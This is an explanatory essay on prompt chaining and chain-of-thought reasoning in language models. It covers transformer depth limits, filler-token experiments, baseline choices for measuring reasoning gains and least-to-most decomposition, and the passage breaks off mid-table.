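# Prompt chaining as a way to steer and examine the reasoning of language models without fine-tuning

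## What is prompt chaining, and what does it leave unchanged in the model?

Prompt chaining is a way of using a language model in several steps. A program sends the model a prompt, then includes some or all of the response in a second prompt. In *Prompt Chaining in Practice*, for example, Lazarev (2025) had a model sort paper abstracts into five themes, write a paragraph on each theme, and assemble the paragraphs into a finished section for a monthly digest of education research. The second and third prompts each included text from the previous step. The model is not retrained, and only the text it is given changes from step to step.

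### How a fixed model can behave differently

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I went to the", after which "market" and "beach" each get some probability. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation on the longer sequence, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Each round depends on all the text before it, including the original prompt and the model's own earlier words (*Advancing mathematics research with generative AI*, 2025). The model's context is all the text it can read at a given moment. A call is one run of the model on one prompt, up to the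 end of the reply.

The model calculates the probabilities using billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them so that the model gets better at predicting enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, while prompting leaves them unchanged.

In *Language Model Cascades*, Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) use a compact notation that shows the difference between prompting a model with examples and fine-tuning it on them. Write θ for the weights, Q for a question, A for an answer and D for a small set of solved examples. Asking the model the question means sampling from p(A | Q, θ), the probability of each answer given the question and the weights. Pasting D into the prompt gives p(A | Q, D, θ), with the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning on D gives p(A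 | Q, θ′), where θ′ is the updated weights and D is no longer in the context. Either method may improve the answers.

A prompt changes a model's input but not its procedure, roughly as entering a different number changes what a calculator displays. Language models are also stateless, the term Sumers and colleagues use for keeping no information between calls. Products that appear to remember their users store text and paste it into later prompts. Once a chain has finished, sending its first prompt again produces exactly the same probabilities as before the chain began. A chain therefore cannot teach a model anything permanently. If it helps, it does so by giving some call more useful text than that call would otherwise have had.

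### The chain written out

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines a prompt chain as two or more prompt templates used in succession, where the output from the first fills in the second. A template is a piece of text with blanks in it. Let x be the input, T₁ and T₂ the two templates, and p(· | c) the model's probabilities over all possible replies to a context c. Then a chain of two calls is

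y₁ ~ p(· | T₁(x))

y₂ ~ p(· | T₂(x, y₁))

where "~" means "is a sample from". The first reply, y₁, is an intermediate output: text that one call hands to a later one. The second reply is the result. The weights do not appear because they are the same in both lines. Some chains use a different model for each call, and then each model keeps its own weights throughout.

Whoever writes T₂ decides what the second call receives, which may include the whole of x, only y₁, or one sentence of y₁. Ordinary code can inspect the intermediate output before the next call and, depending on the result, retry the call that produced it, take another branch or stop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, calls such a check a gate and gives the example of a chain that writes an outline, tests whether it meets certain criteria, and only then writes the document. A person can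 also edit y₁ by hand before the second call.

Because y₁ is a random draw, so is the path the chain takes. With no code in between, the probability of a given final result is

p(y₂ | x) = Σ p(y₂ | T₂(x, y₁)) · p(y₁ | T₁(x))

with the sum running over every possible y₁. Dohan and colleagues write down a sum of the same form for a model that produces a "thought" between question and answer, and they note that nobody can compute it in practice, since there are far too many possible strings. A single run follows one y₁ and ignores the rest. Longer chains repeat the pattern, in a straight line or with branches that split and rejoin.

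### A train and a bus

A small problem shows how the parts work. A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. Buses leave the arrival station at 20 past each hour. Which bus does the passenger catch? The train arrives at 17:25, five minutes after the 17:20 bus leaves, so the passenger catches the 18:20.

A direct answer has no written reasoning before it, so the whole reply is "18:20". The arrival time never appears. If the reply were "17:20", a reader could not tell whether the model added the times wrongly or added them correctly and then picked the wrong bus.

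With chain-of-thought, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, within the same call: the train arrives at 14:50 plus 2:35, which is 17:25; the 17:20 bus has left; the passenger catches the 18:20. When the model chooses a bus, "17:25" is already in its context, along with the original question.

As a prompt chain, the problem takes two calls. The first prompt contains the departure time, the length of the journey and an instruction to give only the arrival time. The model replies "17:25". The second prompt states that a passenger reaches the station at 17:25 and that buses leave at 20 past each hour, and includes a question about the first bus the passenger can catch. The model replies "18:20". The second template omits the train, so the second call has an isolated context, which means it contains only the information needed for that step.

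Suppose the first call wrongly returns "17:15". The second call reasons correctly from that time and returns "17:20", so a ten-minute error becomes an error of an hour. Nothing in the second call's context could have exposed the mistake, because it includes neither the 14:50 nor the 2 hours 35 minutes. A gate that tests only whether the intermediate output looks like a time of day would let 17:15 through, but one that does the addition in code would catch it, as would a person who checked the sum.

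A chain can also reach the correct final answer from a wrong intermediate output. If the first call had returned "17:35", also ten minutes off, the chain would still have ended at 18:20, as it does for any arrival time from 17:21 to 18:20. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the intermediate output was correct. As a hypothetical example, suppose the first call returns the correct time, 17:25, nine times in ten and the second call never errs. The chain is then right 90% of the time if the tenth reply is always 17:15, but every time if that reply is always 17:35.

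### What a chain is not

Chain-of-thought has a confusingly similar name. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Natural Language Processing*, distinguish it from prompt chaining by the number of runs. Chain-of-thought is one run of the model with one context, while prompt chaining is several runs with different but interdependent prompts. A program can therefore act between the steps of a chain. In the one-call version of the train problem, the model goes straight from "17:25" to the bus, with everything it has read and written still in its context. In the two-call version, a program receives the 17:25 first and can check it, change it, or withhold the rest of the earlier text from the second call. The methods can be combined, since any call in a chain can include chain-of-thought.

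A chatbot conversation technically meets the formal definition of a prompt chain. The model is stateless, so the chat software normally resends the earlier exchange with each new message, and later prompts therefore contain earlier replies. But in a conversation, a person writes each new prompt after reading the last reply, and the old text accumulates in the context by default. In a prompt chain in the usual sense, a developer writes the templates beforehand, can run them on a thousand inputs, and chooses what text each call includes.

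Developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning before they answer, without being prompted to. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early example. This training changes the weights, but they stay fixed when the model is used, as in any other model, and the reasoning takes place within a single call. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, developers can no longer turn this reasoning off on several of the newest Claude models, although most of those models still answer easy questions directly. In a chain built on a reasoning model, the model reasons within each call, and the program often passes only the answer to the next one.

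Schluntz and Zhang distinguish workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs the process and chooses its own tools. Prompt chaining is a type of workflow. An agent given the train problem might look up the timetable, discover that the train is running late and search for a taxi, without anyone having specified those steps. Chains that branch fall in between. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes a customer-support system in which one prompt routes the request and others retrieve an answer, select a tool, review for safety and summarise, all within a graph that allows branching and retries. The paper calls this an agent, but by Schluntz and Zhang's distinction it is a workflow, provided that the routing prompt only selects among paths that a programmer laid out. The terms are used loosely, so how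 the next step is chosen is a better guide than the label.

Prefilling, another way to steer a fixed model with chosen text, means writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* gives a simple example: a developer who wants a product's name and price as JSON, a structured data format, starts the reply with an opening brace, and the model continues from there without the usual polite preamble. This works because each new token depends on all the text before it, whoever wrote it. In the train problem, someone could start the reply with a false arrival time, "The train arrives at 17:15, so", and see which bus the model chooses. In a chain, the same false time would arrive in the prompt as outside information, whereas a prefill presents it as something the model has already written. Prefilling is important for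 research on how answers depend on reasoning, but some commercial products are phasing it out. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject requests that end in a prefilled reply. To resume an interrupted response, Anthropic now advises developers to quote the unfinished text in a new user message and ask the model to continue, which in effect replaces the prefill with a step in a prompt chain.

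### Where the practice came from, and three reasons for it

Wu, Terry and Cai introduced the name "Chaining" in *AI Chains* (October 2021). They credited the idea to crowdsourcing, where people had long split large jobs into small tasks for separate workers. *PromptChainer*, a visual editor for building chains, followed in March 2022, and Dohan and colleagues published a formal treatment in July. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) lists other tools from 2022, including Dust, a web service for building applications on language models, and LangChain, a programming library that later made chains popular with software developers.

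People chain prompts for three reasons, and evidence that it works for one does not show that it works for the others. Many do it to get better answers. Lazarev compared the digest chain with a single long prompt that asked for the same work at once. The single prompt failed in three of six runs, either going off topic or returning only a list of themes. The chain succeeded, but Lazarev ran it only once, so its reported success rate of 100% rests on one attempt. The single prompt also told the model to do the first two stages "internally" and to leave any preliminary notes out of its reply, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of using several calls from the benefit of writing the steps down.

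Others chain prompts for control. They want the work done in a certain order, with a check after the second step or a human decision before the last. The remaining reason is inspection, to see what the model produced on the way to its answer. Anthropic's advice has moved towards control and inspection. *Chain complex prompts for stronger performance*, an earlier Anthropic guide, put accuracy first among the reasons to chain, ahead of clarity and ease of tracing faults. In its current guide, Anthropic says that Claude "handles most multistep reasoning internally" and recommends explicit chains for developers who need to look at intermediate outputs or enforce a particular sequence of steps. This is a vendor's guidance about its own models, not experimental evidence, but it is consistent with the arrival of models that reason without being prompted to.

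In the faulty run of the train problem, the log shows that the second call received "17:15" and nothing else about the train, so the wrong bus must result from that figure or from a mistake in the second call itself. The log doesn't show how the first call produced 17:15.

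## Why does writing out steps help a model whose weights are fixed, and by how much?

Text added to a model's context can help in three ways. It can supply information, such as when a program pastes today's timetable into the prompt. It can let the model do more steps of calculation, because the model can use the results it has written down as input for later steps. It can also make some continuations more likely. For example, adding "Let's think step by step" to a question can lead the model to write an explanation when it would otherwise have given just a number.

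A single line of text often has all of these effects at once. When the model in the train problem writes "17:25", it can use that arrival time to choose a bus, it has finished the addition before choosing, and it becomes less likely to answer "17:20". Anyone designing a chain still needs to distinguish the effects, because each problem has a different remedy. If a call lacks information, someone has to fetch it. If it lacks room to calculate, the model should write out its working. If the model only needs a nudge towards reasoning, one phrase may be enough.

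### Why a transformer runs out of steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in layers. The model represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers. Each layer updates every list by bringing in numbers from earlier tokens, an operation called attention, and then doing a small calculation on the result. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the probabilities for the next token.

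A language model passes every input through the same number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layer below has produced. A model with four layers can therefore perform at most four updates in a row, each depending on the one before, between reading a question and choosing the first token of its reply. A longer question gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of consecutive updates.

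Writing a token gets around the limit because the token chosen at the top of the model goes back in at the bottom as input, and all four layers can build on it. After T written tokens, the longest possible sequence of dependent updates rises from 4 to 4(T + 1). Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. If the model works out a number in layer 3 but doesn't write it down, it can use that number for later tokens only in layer 4, the last layer.

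In a prompt chain, an intermediate output enters the next call as ordinary input, so it also starts again at the bottom layer, just as "17:25" does when the model wrote it earlier in the same call. The argument therefore gives a reason to write steps down but no reason to split them across several calls, and only experiments can show whether splitting them helps.

### A ball under five cups

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup at position 2. Someone swaps the cups at positions 2 and 5, then those at 1 and 4, 3 and 5, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 1 and 5. Where is the ball?

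A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces 5, 5, 3, 1, 1, 5. Each digit depends on only the previous digit and one swap. A thousand swaps would need a thousand digits, but none would be harder to produce than these.

To answer directly, the model has to process all six swaps before it writes anything. It could merge neighbouring swaps in parallel, reducing six rearrangements to three, then two, then one. That takes three rounds, and 64 swaps would take only six rounds, so a model with dozens of layers could in principle answer quite long lists directly. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list while the number of layers is fixed, so this method fails once the list is long enough.

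Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a harder version, in which every step can rearrange all five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. With the partial results written out, the models learned the task well. To test whether written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from during training, the researchers trained other models to predict the same partial results without receiving them back as input. Those models did not solve the task. When the task was adding numbers modulo 7, which a transformer can do largely in parallel, shallow models trained the same way managed inputs of reasonable length, although writing the steps still worked better on long ones.

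### The theorems and their assumptions

Could some cleverer method track the ball through a list of any length without writing anything down? Under a standard conjecture, no. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve as the number of written steps grows. They assumed that the precision of the model's numbers increases slowly, with the logarithm of the length of the text. Li and colleagues kept the precision constant. Here n is the length of the input:

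| Written steps | Precision grows with log n | Constant precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | At most AC⁰ |
| About log n | At most L | At most AC⁰ |
| About n | At least every regular language | At least every problem solvable by circuits of about n gates |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input, if some gates can take a majority vote. AC⁰ is the same without the majority gates, and its circuits cannot compute whether a long string of bits has an odd number of ones. L contains the problems solvable with a small amount of working memory, proportional to log n. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one pass from left to right. The cup problem is of this type, with the ball's position as the state. P contains the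 problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and P/poly contains those that circuits of polynomial size can solve.

Merrill and Sabharwal's general result for t(n) written steps is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

A transformer that writes t(n) steps can compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can compute in about t(n) steps. It cannot compute anything that needs more than about t(n) + log n memory. The proof for regular languages uses the same procedure as the cup example. The transformer writes one state for each input symbol, working out each new state from the previous state and the next unread symbol. Li and colleagues instead have each written token record the output of one gate in a circuit, so that later tokens can look up the outputs they depend on.

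Writing out log n steps hardly helps, as that row shows, because such a short text has few possible versions. Ten binary tokens can take only 1,024 values, and log n binary tokens can take only n. A parallel machine can try all of these at once and keep the consistent one. When the number of steps grows in proportion to n, the number of possibilities grows exponentially, and trying them all is no longer practical.

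These results depend on idealisations. In constructing their transformers, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention averages equally over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, and they slightly modify the step that rescales the model's numbers. Their general construction also stops a token from attending to itself. Li and colleagues allow a different set of weights for each input length. They prove outright that written steps add power at constant precision, but at the higher precision, the corresponding claim about the cup problem depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve.

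The theorems alone also cannot predict how a particular model will perform. The limits concern inputs that grow without bound, so they do not imply that a large commercial model will fail on six or even sixty swaps. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, training may not find them.

### Do extra tokens help if they say nothing?

In their 2022 paper on chain-of-thought, Wei and colleagues tested whether writing any tokens would help by giving the model more computation. They had a model write a row of dots as long as the working it would otherwise have needed. According to Li and colleagues, accuracy was no better than with a direct answer. Under Li and colleagues' theory, the dots don't help because they are all the same, so writing one carries no result back to the bottom layer.

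Dots do add tokens for the model to work on in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task where that would be enough. In their version of the 3SUM problem, the model gets a list of digit strings and must decide whether any three have digits that sum to a multiple of 10 in every column. In the list 14, 38, 27, 68, the strings 14, 38 and 68 qualify because their first digits sum to 10 and their second digits sum to 20. A model can add all the pairs of strings at once, using one dot's position for each pair, and then check in the next layer whether a third string completes the sum.

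Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on this problem. With lists of 12 strings of three digits each, it reached 100% accuracy when filler dots separated the question from the answer and 66%, close to chance, when nothing did. On a second task, matching pairs in a disguised list, the best accuracy was 78.7% without filler, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with the steps written out.

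The models learned to use the dots only when their training data included written solutions in which the pair sums could all be computed independently. Models trained on filler alone did no better than models without it, and neither did most of those trained on step-by-step solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Because human reasoning usually has this kind of dependence, the researchers thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had shown no gain from it in earlier tests.

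Newer models do benefit from filler text. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer maths problems with no working, and put a count such as "1 2 3 ..." between the problem and the answer. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% with no filler and 51.0% with a count to 300. Repeating the problem five times gave 51.2%. Dots and lorem ipsum placeholder text worked about as well as counting. On generated arithmetic problems, a count to 100 raised accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%, while a count to 1,000 gave a smaller gain.

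The earliest model to improve measurably was Claude Opus 3, from 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing on the arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler but rose to 68.3% when the problem was repeated. So the effect is real but varies between models, and repeating the problem was generally more reliable than adding filler.

Greenblatt tested whether the filler simply cued Opus 4.5 to treat the problem with more care by changing the instructions. Accuracy was 50.4% with no explanation of the filler and 51.1% when the prompt described the numbers as distractors, so the wording hardly mattered. The filler's position did matter in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which covers two models with publicly available weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On a task that involved finding a letter's position in two steps, filler after the question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from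 61% to 70%, while filler before the question had no effect. This is as expected if the model uses the extra tokens for computation, since attention runs only backwards and a token placed before the question cannot attend to it.

On the competition problems, though, most of the benefit of written reasoning came from what the model wrote rather than from the extra tokens. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of them when Greenblatt allowed it up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. That was a gain of about 45 percentage points, compared with about 6 from filler tokens.

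### Triggering reasoning from inside the model

Finally, text can help by making the model more likely to continue with reasoning. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) produced this effect without changing the prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal numbers into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features active under chain-of-thought prompts with those active under direct prompts to find candidate features linked to reasoning. They then gave the model a direct prompt and increased the activation of one such feature while the model chose the first token of its reply.

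The intervention raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% for an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. He and colleagues interpret this as activating a hidden reasoning mechanism, but average replies also grew from 17 tokens to 83. The intervention got the model to write out some working, and that working may well explain the gain in accuracy. The replies were still much shorter than the 234 tokens that the chain-of-thought prompt produced, which suggests that much of ordinary chain-of-thought is unnecessary for problems at this level.

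The researchers also tried the reverse, suppressing 25 of these features in another model, Qwen3-4B, throughout its chain-of-thought replies. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1% even though the replies became slightly longer, so length alone clearly wasn't enough. It is harder to tell whether the suppression removed reasoning in particular or damaged the model more broadly. Accuracy did not fall on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but it was already only 18.8% there, so it had little room to fall.

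He and colleagues found good evidence that the feature does not simply respond to the look of step-by-step prose. They wrote a pseudo-reasoning prompt that asked Llama to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore", do no calculation, and then answer. The feature was less active under this prompt than under a direct prompt, whereas prompts such as "Solve carefully" activated it strongly. The researchers did not report how many answers were right under the pseudo-reasoning prompt, so the experiment leaves open whether writing steps without calculation would have improved accuracy.

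### When written steps do harm

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Boule or Baguette?* that a model can gain less from writing out steps as problems get longer, although the theorems might suggest the opposite. They generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it was true or false. They fine-tuned some models to write the proof before the verdict and others to give only the verdict. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

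The title refers to the shapes of two loaves. On broad, shallow sets of problems (the boule), which contain many different statements with fairly short proofs, the models that wrote proofs usually did better. On narrow, deep sets (the baguette), the models that answered directly did better, by as much as 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion weights. That largest gap was on a variant of the pigeonhole principle, the fact that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two. Proofs of such statements can be exponentially long. In the plain version, though, one can reach the right answer without a long proof by comparing the number of pigeons with the number of holes.

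The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes, but on deep problems they often failed to finish. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a Kempner Institute blog post about the work, Tong and Çakar suggest that long traces "dilute the information needed to reach the right answer". These results are consistent with the theorems, which establish that a correct trace of the right length would work but don't guarantee that a trained model will produce one. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned their models on proofs, so the 50 points measure a difference between two ways of training. Prompting a fixed model may not have the same effect.

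### Early measurements

Researchers usually measure how much chain-of-thought helps by subtracting a model's accuracy without written reasoning from its accuracy with it. Wei and colleagues made the method widely known in 2022, when they compared prompts whose worked examples included the reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only answers. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that chain-of-thought helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more, and made most models with fewer than 10 billion worse. That threshold has since disappeared. In He and colleagues' tests, a chain-of-thought prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, from 7.9% to 59.7% on GSM8K.

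Kojima and colleagues showed in 2022 that the worked examples were not essential. Their method is a prompt chain with two calls. The first prompt consists of the question and the phrase "Let's think step by step", and the model returns its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first, adds all of that reasoning, and ends with a cue for the final answer, so that the model returns the answer in a form that a program can mark. The gains grew with model size, and smaller models of the time benefited little.

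In 2024, Sprague and colleagues compared results across many kinds of task and concluded that chain-of-thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. More recent results broadly agree. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of 0.7 points. A study by He and colleagues recorded losses on GPQA, where Qwen3-4B dropped from 32.8% to 18.8%. Those figures are somewhat suspect because the chain-of-thought replies averaged 510 tokens and hardly varied in length, so many of them probably hit a limit before reaching an answer.

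A 2025 report from the Wharton School by Meincke, Mollick, Mollick and Shapiro described the "decreasing value" of chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt still helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models, probably because they already write out their reasoning. Greenblatt's 45-point difference for Opus 4.5, measured later the same year, shows how much the reasoning itself could still help.

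### Two ways to get a direct answer

The same problem affects models whose reasoning mode is switched off. If a researcher asks for the answer alone and the model writes out its working anyway, both conditions in the comparison include written reasoning. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 had done nothing to prevent this. They then measured how much it matters in 36 models: a main panel of 29 with publicly available weights, six larger ones, and Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship run with its reasoning mode off.

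Each model answered the same questions in three ways. For chain-of-thought, the prompt ended with Kojima's phrase. For what the researchers call the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer. For the forced baseline, they prefilled the start of the answer and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens. They repeated this with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates so that the result would not depend on the quirks of one wording. The main tests were GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks.

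The models often ignored the request. When given it, they wrote more than 16 tokens in an average of 43% of answers on each of the maths tests and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. A long answer may not contain reasoning, so the researchers had another language model classify a sample of 2,525 answers. Its classifications agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. About two thirds of the long answers on the maths tests contained a step towards the solution, compared with at most 1% of the short ones.

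Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of the 36 models on both maths tests. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain-of-thought improved its score by 2.7 points over the requested baseline (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and by 16.0 points over the forced baseline (12.5 to 19.5). Both calculations used the same chain-of-thought answers. The gains differed because, in the requested baseline, the model answered at length 79% of the time despite being asked for the answer alone.

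A short formula accounts for most of the gap. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its accuracy when forced, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long requested answers are about as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, then

gain over the requested baseline ≈ (1 − w)(C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Its underlying assumption is only roughly right. Across the panel on MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for chain-of-thought and 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions. The formula worked well on MATH-500 and less well on GSM8K. It failed on HotpotQA, where the answers are often long names and length is a poor indicator of reasoning.

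### How the baseline decides the conclusion

On GSM8K, the rate at which models ignored the request and wrote out their working, w, ranged from 0% to 100%. If w were the same for every model, the requested baseline would shrink all the gains by a similar proportion and leave their order mostly intact. When w varies, the order can change. Consider two hypothetical models that both reach 80% with chain-of-thought. Model A scores 30% when forced to answer at once, and Model B scores 50%, so A gains 50 points over the forced baseline and B gains 30. If A writes out its working in 80% of its requested answers and B never does, A's requested accuracy is about 70% and B's stays at 50%. A then gains only 10 points over the requested baseline, while B still gains 30. The choice of baseline therefore reverses which model appears to benefit more from reasoning.

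Ariel and colleagues found that changing the baseline reversed the order of about one pair of models in five. The share was 18% on BIG-Bench Hard and, on the two maths tests, 20% for GSM8K and 21% for MATH-500. Not all of these pairs were nearly tied. On MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs that differed by more than 5 points under both baselines changed order. Changing the prompt template while keeping the same baseline reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs.

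The wording of the request also had a large effect. When the prompt gave no instruction about working, every GSM8K answer was long, and switching baselines reversed almost half of the pairs. A third of answers were still long when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", and switching baselines then reversed 16.3% of the pairs. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six wordings tested.

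Some familiar conclusions depend on which baseline is used. Ariel and colleagues tested the often-reported finding that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought in eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the finding held in seven series under the requested baseline but only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series under the requested baseline and all eight under the forced one. Showing a model five example problems with answers but no working appeared to lower GSM8K accuracy by 5.67 points under the requested baseline and raise it by 2.87 points under the forced one. The examples had almost stopped the models from writing out their working, cutting the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. The apparent harm therefore came largely from losing reasoning that the requested baseline was supposed to exclude.

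The right baseline depends on the purpose. A developer who will ask a model for short answers, and wants to know whether adding "Let's think step by step" is worthwhile, needs the requested baseline, which gives a gain of 2.7 points for Qwen4-Max on MATH-500. Someone who wants to know how much the written reasoning contributes needs the forced baseline, which gives a gain of 16.0 points, although starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disturb the answer in other ways. In a simulated choice of which third of the panel should receive chain-of-thought, picking by forced gains when short answers would actually be requested rather than forced lost an extra 13.08 points per chosen model on MATH-500.

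The forced baseline is also becoming harder to obtain. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, and recent Claude models also reject prefilled replies. For a model with both restrictions, a researcher can only ask for a direct answer and count how often the model gives one.

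## How does a chain split a hard question into easier ones?

A decomposition chain splits a question into subquestions and combines their answers. Its designer must decide who writes the subquestions, what text each call receives and when the chain stops. Most of the best-known chains of this kind date from 2022, when models often failed to answer a question even though they could answer its parts.

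### Having the facts without combining them

A language model may correctly give Nikola Tesla's age at death (86) and the element with atomic number 86 (radon), but still fail when a single question asks for the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press and colleagues defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-step questions a model gets wrong, counting only those where it answers both steps correctly on their own. In the GPT-3 models they tested, the gap was around 40% and did not shrink with size, even though larger models recalled more facts.

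Their remedy, self-ask, uses worked examples to show a model how to write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat until it can answer the original question. For the Tesla question, the model would first write and answer "How old was Tesla when he died?", then do the same with "Which element has atomic number 86?" When all of this happens in one call, self-ask is a structured form of chain-of-thought. It becomes a prompt chain when a program stops the model after each follow-up question, gets an answer from a search engine, and adds it to the text before the model continues. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions written by Press and colleagues, self-ask without search scored about 11 points higher than chain-of-thought.

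The gap has narrowed since then. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. Among Llama 3 models, which had to answer immediately, it fell from 72% at 1 billion weights to 39% at 405 billion. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2022 ones, because the prompts contained short input-output pairs instead of full questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without written steps, correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones.

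In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models answered nearly all the individual steps of 20 two-step questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the full questions. A typical error was to give the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) objects that the gap mixes two problems, unreliable recall of facts and failure to combine them. A model may answer a subquestion correctly once but fail the two-step question because it can't recall the fact reliably. Splitting the question does not supply a missing fact. To separate these problems, the paper's protocol first checks that a model gives the same fact under several wordings.

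### Least-to-most prompting, prompt by prompt

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) split a problem and solve it in separate calls. The first prompt contains worked examples of splitting, followed by the new problem, and the model returns a list of subquestions. The program adds the original question to the end of the list, then asks the questions in order, one per call, including all the earlier questions and answers in each prompt. The first call therefore determines how many calls follow.

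A longer version of the train problem shows the whole process. The first prompt is:

```
A library opens at 9:00. Ana arrives 20 minutes later and
stays for 50 minutes. When does she leave?
To answer "When does she leave?", first answer:
"When does Ana arrive?"
```

A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. Buses
leave the arrival station at 20 past each hour and take 45
minutes to reach the harbour. Ferries leave the harbour on
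the hour and at half past. Which ferry does the passenger
catch?
To answer "Which ferry does the passenger catch?", first
answer:
```

The model returns "When does the train arrive?", "Which bus does the passenger catch?" and "When does the bus reach the harbour?". Code extracts the text between the quotation marks and adds the ferry question, which makes four questions to ask. The second prompt is:

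```
A library opens at 9:00. Ana arrives 20 minutes later and
stays for 50 minutes.
When does Ana arrive? 9:00 plus 20 minutes is 9:20.
When does she leave? Ana arrives at 9:20. 9:20 plus 50
minutes is 10:10.
```

A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. Buses
leave the arrival station at 20 past each hour and take 45
minutes to reach the harbour. Ferries leave the harbour on
the hour and at half past.
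When does the train arrive?
```

The model returns "14:50 plus 2 hours 35 minutes is 17:25." The program adds this reply to the prompt, then the next question, and calls the model again. By the fifth and last call, the prompt still begins with the library example and the timetable, and then continues:

```
When does the train arrive? 14:50 plus 2 hours 35 minutes
is 17:25.
Which bus does the passenger catch? The train arrives at
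17:25. The 17:20 has left, so the passenger catches the
18:20.
When does the bus reach the harbour? The bus leaves at
18:20. 18:20 plus 45 minutes is 19:05.
Which ferry does the passenger catch?
```

The third prompt is the same text up to the bus question, and the fourth continues up to the harbour question. The last reply gives the 19:30 ferry. Each call requires at most one new step, but every prompt includes the full timetable.

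Zhou and colleagues compared least-to-most with chain-of-thought on code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
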